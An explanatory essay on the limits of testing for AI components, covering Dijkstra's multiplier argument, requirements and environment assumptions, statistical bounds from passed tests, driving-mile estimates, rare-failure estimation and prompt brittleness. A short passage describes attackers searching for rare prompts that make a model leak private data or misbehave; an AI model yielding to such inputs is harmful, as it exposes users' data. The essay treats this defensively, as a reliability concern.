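# Why passing tests cannot guarantee that an AI component acts correctly

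## What do a test, a confidence score and a guarantee each claim?

An AI component is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Such components drive cars, move money and run commands on computers. Developers learn most of what they know about how well a component works from testing, which means running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. But a test suite holds finitely many inputs, and a component in use meets others that nobody tried. Two other kinds of evidence often accompany passed tests. A confidence score is a number attached to an output and meant to express how likely that output is to be right. A guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case within stated assumptions.

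### Why testing is sampling

The classic argument for the limits of testing predates modern AI and concerns a piece of hardware. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a machine at Dijkstra's university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each factor can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 million billion. A single multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, testing every pair would take about 11,400 years; Dijkstra's own figure was more than 10,000. Hardware has improved since, and at a billion multiplications a second the same test would take seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing all of those at the same speed would take some 10²² years.

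The multiplier will perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but we want all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to do. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, can test only a small fraction of the possible pairs and may miss whole classes of awkward ones. It follows, as Dijkstra wrote, that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". One wrong product refutes the claim that all products are right, but a billion right products don't prove it, because the multiplier may still err on a pair that wasn't tested.

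Dijkstra's sentence is a little too strong, and Hillel Wayne lists the exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If the set of inputs is small, a tester can try all of them. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 input pairs, which even Dijkstra's machine would have finished within a few seconds. Tests also show whether the program is correct on the inputs tested. And a tester can divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then test one member of each.

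None of this helps much with a language model. If users write prompts of only 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible word sequences. Dividing them into classes requires a proof that the component treats all members of a class alike. No such proof exists even for obvious paraphrases, so their effect has to be measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures, among other things, whether an agent (a model that calls tools and takes actions in sequence) still succeeds when the user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

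Dijkstra's own way out was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to argue from its structure. Proof methods start there.

### Right by what standard?

For a multiplier, arithmetic defines what "correct" means. Most systems act on the world outside themselves, and for them "correct" can mean several things, one of which may hold when another does not. The standard terms for these come largely from the software engineer Michael Jackson, whose paper *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses a lift as an example. The *requirement* is a condition the customer wants in the world, in this case that the lift comes to a floor when someone presses the button for it. The control program cannot move the car directly, but it can switch a motor and read sensors. The *specification* states precisely what the program must do, or must never do, with the motor and sensors. *Environment assumptions*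 are what the designers take to be true of the world in which the system runs. The designers need them to argue that a program that meets the specification will make the car move as required.

Jackson's numbers show how the argument goes. The sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it. A car whose motor stops while it is rising coasts another 8 inches. The specification tells the program to cut the motor when the sensor switches on, so the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. Jackson writes the general relation as

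E, S ⊢ R

which means that from the environment assumptions E and the specification S one can deduce the requirement R with no further knowledge of the world. If worn brakes let the car coast 12 inches, passengers step out over a gap of nearly four inches, and the program has still done everything in its specification. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, put a second relation beside this one for software that AI agents write: the program P must satisfy S. Tests and proofs of the program bear on that second relation. They leave open whether S was the right thing to ask for and whether E is true.

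A landing in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how a gap in E can lead to deaths. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft's ground spoilers, wing panels that help it slow down, extended only if both main landing gears each carried at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress their shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both turned faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers needed compression on both sides. The Lufthansa A320 touched down lightly on its right gear, 770 metres along a wet 2,800-metre runway. Its left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

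On this account, the braking logic did what its designers had specified. They had in effect assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon have weight on both legs or both sets of wheels spinning, but for nine seconds it had neither. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* suggests that the designers may have relied on a false belief, that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. On a film of water, the plane can move without its wheels turning. Speed and wind also contributed to the accident. The crew came in about 20 knots fast after a windshear warning, and they had a strong tailwind.

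Tests tend to reflect the assumptions of the people who design them. Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so a car tested only in cool weather could pass every test and still release its handbrake on a hot day. Proofs also depend on assumptions. Wayne insists that a proof shows conformance to a specification, and that a conforming program can still have bugs because the specification is incomplete or rests on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

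### Who decides that an output is right?

Sion and April define a test suite as a finite set of pairs of an input and an *oracle*, which is whatever decides if the observed output or action was correct. For the multiplier, the oracle can be a second method of multiplying. For a summary of a contract or a reply to a customer, it may be a person, a stored reference answer or another language model. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an agent broke rules such as the one against exposing personal data. A "pass" therefore means that the oracle accepted the output, and the oracle can be wrong. Sion and April note that when one agent misreads a specification and writes both the program and its tests, the program passes because the tests contain the same mistake.

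With an oracle, we can ask how often a component fails, but the answer depends on the mix of cases it faces. The *operational distribution* gives the probability of each case occurring in real use. The *failure probability* is the chance that the component fails on a case drawn from that distribution. It is the sum, over all cases, of the probability that the case occurs times the probability that the component fails on it. A *residual failure* is a way of failing that remains in the system after it has passed its tests.

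That calculation contains two sources of chance. The first is which case arrives, and it was the only one for Dijkstra's multiplier, a sound circuit that gives the same product every time. The second is the random sampling that language models usually use to generate their output, which means the same prompt can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between answers to one question prediction noise. Wang combines them with a standard identity, in which the total variance of the score equals the variance, across questions, of the expected score, plus the average, over questions, of the variance within each question.

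Two components can both fail 10% of the time in different ways. Component A always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. Component B fails on any given prompt in one run out of ten. With a pass scored 1 and a failure 0, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both, but it is all data noise for A and all prediction noise for B. The average success rate of 90% doesn't show this difference, which matters because A's users can learn which prompts to avoid, while B's users can run a prompt again. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such cases with a measure called outcome consistency. They run each task several times to get its success rate p̂, then average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. Over many runs, A scores 1 and B scores 0.64; a component that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. When they applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models, they found that recent gains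 in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

If a tester runs a single prompt once on component B, it has a 90% chance of passing. A much worse component that fails half the time could easily pass too, so one pass does little to distinguish the two. B has a 35% chance of passing even ten runs in a row, and the tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a thousand people a day send that prompt, about a hundred of them get a bad result. Wayne's exception for inputs already tested therefore doesn't hold when outputs are random. Operators can fix the random seed to make the output repeatable, but Wang calls this brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. He also warns that repeating the same questions, however many times, reveals only prediction noise and not how the score would change with other questions.

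### Three claims and a score

"These cases passed" is a statement about the past. It is true if the oracle judged the results correctly. If the component is random, the statement covers only the runs that took place, not the next run of the same prompt. Tests are mostly valuable when they fail, because a failure is a concrete bug that someone can look at. Wayne prefers testing for this reason, since even a little of it may find a real fault, whereas a little formal verification does not get you much.

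The claim "failures are rarer than one in a thousand, with 95% confidence" also covers cases that were not tested. Aviation uses claims about rates too. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Deriving a bound on the failure rate from passed tests requires test cases drawn at random from the operational distribution, a trustworthy oracle and a statistical method. The 95% means that the method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. Because the bound limits only the overall failure rate, the component could still fail every time on a particular case, provided that case is rare enough.

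The statement "No case covered by the assumptions fails" has a different logical form because it allows no exceptions. A *guarantee by construction* is a proof of such a statement based on how the system is built. For example, an engineer can prove from the circuit diagram that the multiplier adds its partial products and carries correctly. This proof covers all 2⁵⁴ input pairs without running any of them, but it assumes that the gates work as the diagram describes. If one overheats and stops working that way, the guarantee no longer holds, and the proof gives no probability that the result is correct.

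A confidence score differs from all of these because it accompanies a single output. Such scores are usually judged by their *calibration*, which means that the fraction of correct answers at each confidence level matches that level, so 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. Calibration therefore describes a group of outputs. Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, one in a hundred answers marked 99% is wrong, and the score does not identify which one. The "95% confidence" of a statistical bound has a different meaning, since it describes a conclusion drawn from a whole set of tests.

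### What changes when the component acts

All of this applies to a component that only answers questions. One that acts is harder to vouch for, partly because some effects cannot be undone. A wrong answer on a screen does little harm if someone catches it in time, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure the severity of an agent's violations separately from their frequency. They keep both out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

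Errors also add up over a task. Dijkstra noted that if each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ. The same arithmetic applies to a sequence of actions if every action must succeed and the errors are independent. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all steps succeed is about 95% for fifty steps (0.999⁵⁰) and 37% for a thousand. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance for fifty steps is about 61%. To complete a fifty-step task 99.9% of the time, an agent can fail on only about one step in 50,000.

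In practice, steps are seldom independent. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, in which case the formula underestimates the chance of success. The formula overestimates that chance if the 99.9% comes from tests that each began in a clean state, because an agent that has just misread a file takes its next step from a situation those tests did not include.

The deeper difference from the multiplier is that an agent's actions help to determine its later inputs, while the multiplier's answer to one pair has no influence on which pair comes next. If an agent moves a file, it will later search a directory without that file, and a car that brakes late reaches the next junction at a different speed and distance. The operational distribution therefore depends partly on the component itself, and test cases recorded from a human driver, or from last year's version, come from a different distribution.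 Jackson likewise argued that assumptions have to describe the environment as it will be with the system installed and running, and warned that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict under that condition.

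## How much does a run of passed tests prove?

Suppose a tester could remove the difficulties described so far, so that the test cases are independent random draws from the operational distribution, the oracle is never wrong, and the component stays the same during and after the test. Real tests seldom meet these conditions, so the results below are close to the best that testing can offer.

### The bound from n passes

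Let p be the failure probability. The component passes one case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes would be a remarkable stroke of luck, so the tester can rule out values of p that would have made the run very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n passes and no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n.

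For example, 3,000 passes without a failure give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure probability. At that bound, a component used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The component may be far better than this, or even perfect, but the test results don't justify claiming so.

| Failure probability to rule out | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence | Failures at a million uses a day |
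|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but showing a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The n in the formula is the number of independent cases, which is easy to overcount when the component is random. Suppose the 3,000 passes come from 30 prompts, each run 100 times. If the component always fails on certain prompts and never on the others, repeating a prompt adds no evidence, so n is only 30 and the bound on failures of that kind is about 1 in 10.

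### Modest targets

Testing can feasibly check a target of one failure in a thousand. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes plans to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was at most one failure per thousand demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. This modest target was acceptable because there were other lines of defence, most notably a simple secondary system with no software in it. The utility company owned a simulator, and the parties agreed that its demands were statistically representative of real ones and that they could judge each response correctly. They settled on 5,000 demands without a failure, a little more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that the software met the target. The licence rested on qualitative arguments,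 and the company volunteered the test as separate evidence.

If one demand fails, the tester could continue on purely statistical grounds, since 6,636 demands with a single failure support the same claim as 4,603 with none. But a regulator is unlikely to license a safety system with a known fault, so the developers have to repair it and start a new test. Littlewood and Wright argue that the length of the new test should depend on when the failure occurred, rather than always being another 4,603 demands. Software that gets enough attempts at the same test will eventually pass it, whatever its true failure probability, and an early failure also counts against the developers' methods. Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must pass another 5,635 in a row. If it fails on the 4,602nd, another 2,033 are enough. The rule still assumes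 that the repair adds no new fault. Repeated attempts cause the same problem when a developer adjusts a prompt or retrains a model and reruns the suite until everything passes.

Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand as near-certainty that it is about one in a thousand. There is still a 1% chance that it lies somewhere between one in a thousand and one, and the analysis does not show how much harm that 1% might contribute.

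AI agents rarely get through hundreds of runs without any failure, so their testers must use a pass rate and the uncertainty around it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author technical report, proposes three verdicts instead of two. The tester runs the agent n times on a scenario, computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, and compares it with a threshold. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".

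Suppose the threshold is an 85% pass rate and an agent passes 90% of its test runs. If it passes nine of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is 60% to 98%, so the test doesn't show whether the agent meets the threshold. The interval is still about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100. The lower end doesn't clear the threshold until about 200 runs, when it reaches 85.1%.

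Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000 every time developers check whether a change has made the agent worse. Developers can reduce this cost with sequential testing, where they look at the results after every run and stop once the evidence crosses a boundary fixed in advance. This saved 78% of the runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments, but it helps little with rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million passes, which would cost $15 million to $45 million at the same prices.

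All the runs behind one verdict repeat the same scenario, so they measure only what Wang calls prediction noise. Passing 50 hand-picked scenarios does not bound the probability of failure in a fifty-first.

### What to expect after a clean record

An operator usually wants to know how likely the system is to run for the next month without failing, and a confidence bound doesn't give that probability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and revises them as evidence comes in.

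Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. It then runs for t hours without failure with probability e^(−λt). An observer who starts from ignorance, with no reason to favour one value of λ over another, watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief in each value of λ is now proportional to e^(−λt₀), because high rates would probably have caused a failure by then. Scaled so that it adds up to one, this belief is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of another t hours without failure is the average of e^(−λt) over it:

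∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

This way of representing ignorance is debatable, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that classical methods give answers of the same order of magnitude. Only a strong prior belief changes the answer much. In their example, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

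The developers' track record can give only limited support for such a belief. If a method of development has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer who starts from ignorance should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A good track record followed by a long test without failures is better evidence than either alone, but in their analysis the improvement is not dramatic.

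### One failure in a billion

The gap between what testing can show and what some uses require is largest in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, uses the example of a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running a single copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. One failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

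Whether the tests can run faster than real time depends on how often the system receives an input. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so its requirement is fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. A system that receives one input a month needs far fewer test cases to meet the same requirement per mission. If each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough to test it. In practice, systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computing for each one, and the tester also has to determine whether each answer is correct.

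A program fails less often as testers find bugs and developers fix them. With enough repairs on record, a statistical model can extrapolate this trend to estimate the program's present reliability without a long test of the final version. Such models work well for modest reliability targets, but for very demanding ones the returns from further testing and repair diminish too quickly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from the testing of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing each of them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years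 of execution.

Butler and Finelli considered an experimental program in which five repairs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and generously assumed that the trend would continue through another eleven orders of magnitude, where nobody had observed it. On that assumption, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

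Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can add a fault of any size, and that another long run without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. This is especially a problem for an AI component, because the fix is often another round of training, which may change behaviour on cases unrelated to the bug.

### Miles on the road

Cars are an easier case than aircraft in one respect, because human drivers provide a benchmark. In the United States in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. For the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. They used the formula derived above, with a mile as the test case:

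n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. An 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The same comparison for injuries takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

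A decade later, robotaxis are in commercial service and have covered distances that were out of reach for a test fleet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The largest part of that distance comes from carrying passengers. Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, put the total at over 220 million miles in March, which implies about 50 million miles in three months. RAND's imaginary fleet would have needed more than two years to drive those 50 million miles.

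This record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, where the human benchmark predicts about 1,025. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and the distance is well beyond the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock said were needed to detect a much smaller improvement. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse.

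The record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and even 270 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that RAND calculated. By the same calculation, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million. At the present pace, Waymo's cars will cover those distances within one or two years, but 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. The national death rate is also only a rough benchmark for Waymo's cars, because it includes deaths on rural roads and motorways.

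The latest figures are the company's own analysis. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Quartz mentions analysts' objection that the results don't carry over to other roads, since the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A record from several years of service also covers more than one version of the software.

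Most importantly, Waymo collected this evidence from cars already in use, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what could be shown before release. Waymo calls the crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its system is ready for the road.

### Credit for other evidence

RAND's calculation leaves out everything known about a car before its road test. Engineers may have verified its emergency braking or driven it through millions of simulated miles, and that evidence seems worth using. Bayesian statistics can include it, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor seldom has grounds for so much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer.

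*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. Before the test, the assessor states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also sets a lower bound on the failure rate, which can't be zero because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

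For a test without failures, that worst case has a simple form. With probability θ, the failure rate equals ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. With probability 1 − θ, it lies just above p, the bound that the assessor hopes to claim, because an unsafe car with that rate has the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then

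θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε, the engineering goal, at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the goal has been met needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to become 95% confident that the death rate is no higher than p. One who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million. One who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, although the two kinds of confidence differ in meaning.

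So the method can save three-quarters of the driving, but only if the assessor can justify the 90% starting value. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and do something simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds that the starting value should be based on the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. New kinds of AI component have little such history.

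The method also cannot support a bound stricter than the engineering goal, however far the vehicle drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below that goal. It works well for modest goals. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs and is allowed to fail once in a thousand miles. If the assessor is already strongly confident that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure are enough, whereas the 3/n rule requires about 3,000.

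The 2020 paper extends the method to cars that receive a major software update or move to a new environment. In these cases, the assessor must justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. The paper also shows that assumptions chosen to be cautious can produce overconfident results, because what counts as cautious depends on what the assessor wants to estimate, such as a bound on the failure rate or its expected value. It concludes that even with these refinements, some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

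### Searching for rare failures

In all the methods so far, the tester waits for failures to turn up in ordinary use. If p is the failure probability and the tester runs n random cases, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, which takes about 10⁸ runs when p = 10⁻⁶.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by drawing test cases from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by its probability in real use divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal can generate every case that fails, the weighted average equals the true failure rate in expectation.

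Suppose a car's vision system fails only in heavy rain at night. These conditions make up one case in 10,000, and the system fails in 1% of them, so the overall failure probability is 10⁻⁶. Estimating this probability with a 10% error takes about 100 million runs if the tester samples from all conditions. It takes about 10,000 if the tester simulates only heavy rain at night and multiplies the measured failure rate by 1/10,000.

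But suppose the system also fails whenever a low sun shines on a wet road, which happens in one case in 100,000. The true failure probability is then eleven times the estimate. The tester's simulations contain no low sun, so they never produce this failure, and the estimate looks as precise as before. Mixing in some ordinary cases could reveal the second failure, but no faster than plain sampling would. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure the kinds of failure that someone has thought of or that a search can find.

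In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried the approach on small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. They tried to estimate how often each model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Because the models were small, Wu and Hilton could establish the true frequencies by running more than four billion random inputs. They limited each method they tested to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

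They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that make the rare token more likely, with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and calculates from it how often they would take the extreme values that produce the token. Extrapolation can therefore give an estimate without finding an input that produces the token. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. However, the setting was favourable because the input distribution was known exactly and the rare output was a single token that a program could recognise without error, whereas harmful advice is much harder to define.

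In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used realistic queries and larger models. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would show a certain unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will almost always pass, and so will one that produces it once in a billion. Pass or fail results would rarely distinguish the two, but the estimates show which one the model is closer to failing.

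The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They fitted this trend to a small set of queries and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts held up for sets up to a thousand times larger, so a test with thousands of queries could warn of failures that appear only among millions.

The method, like the extrapolation from repaired bugs, depends on a trend continuing where nobody has tested, though here the researchers checked the forecasts against larger samples. It also requires later queries to come from the same distribution as the first ones. If users start asking for different things, or someone looks for queries that make the model misbehave, the forecast no longer applies.

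## Why can a component that passed its tests fail on the next case?

The 3/n bound depends on tests drawn at random from real use, an oracle that is never wrong, and a component that nobody has adjusted to fit those tests. If one of these conditions fails, running more tests of the same kind doesn't restore it.

### When real cases differ from the tests

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used in testing or training and those met in use. A short calculation gives its effect on the bound. Let Q(x) be the probability that a tester draws case x, P(x) the probability that x occurs in real use, and f(x) the chance that the component fails on it. The failure probability is then

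Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] · Q(x) f(x)

Importance sampling weights each case x by P(x)/Q(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in testing. If this ratio never exceeds r, the failure probability in use is at most r times the failure probability under test conditions. Suppose a component has passed 3,000 tests, which bounds its failure probability under test conditions at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If some cases are up to 20 times as common in use as in the tests, the bound for use is only 1 in 50. If the tests leave out a kind of case, no number of passes can bound failures of that kind. If that kind makes up 2% of real cases, the component could fail 2% of the time even after passing a million tests.

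*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, had written its 186,000 lines under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs in the language C, and over 97% of new tests that combined several features in valid programs. But the standard collection contains only valid programs, and programmers also rely on a compiler to reject their mistakes. The compiler failed about 50 of 299 new tests, nearly all because it accepted invalid code, such as a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.

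Not every shift does damage. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, changed date formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models handled the changes well. The researchers caution that agents also face other changes in practice, such as when companies migrate databases or replace whole tool libraries.

An agent can also cause a shift through its own actions, because each action changes the situation it faces next. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with random sampling switched off wherever the provider allowed it. The runs still varied, because rounding errors in the model's arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in different orders. An agent in use may therefore reach situations that no test run reached, even on a task from the test suite.

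The most severe shift comes from people who search for inputs that break the component. If one prompt in a billion makes a model leak private data, ordinary users will hardly ever send it, but an attacker can look for such a prompt, send it repeatedly, and share it. P(x) then concentrates on the cases where f(x) is high, and the ratio r has no useful limit. For a component that strangers can reach and have a reason to attack, the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide, and the effort needed to find a failing input matters more.

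### Similar inputs, different answers

A bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry will also carry a 39-tonne one, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. They can't make the same inference about neural networks. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output.

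An adversarial example is usually defined as an input that gets a different label from a nearby input, within a small region where every input should get the same label (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*). Dong, Huang and colleagues prefer to measure what proportion of the region gets the wrong label, because a model with no adversarial examples is very rarely achievable. That proportion is the right measure for random disturbances such as camera noise, but a single mislabelled input may be enough for an attacker.

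The 3/n bound still holds when a small change in the input can sharply change the output, because the bound doesn't depend on how the component handles neighbouring cases. But a tester who hand-picks one wording of a request can't assume that the result covers all similar wordings.

Early language models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Llama-2-70B-chat, from 2023, scored 9% with the worst of several equivalent prompts and 45 percentage points higher with the best.

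*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by altering the text of established sets of questions without changing the correct answers. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of those checked still contained all the crucial information. The table shows the accuracy lost to the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

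| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

When accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, almost one answer in ten may have changed, with 5% going from right to wrong and 4.6% from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance much as Wang did, but used different wordings instead of repeated runs. In the commercial models, more than a quarter of the variance came from questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. In most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the share was about half. The researchers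 ran each wording only once, so some of this variation may be ordinary randomness.

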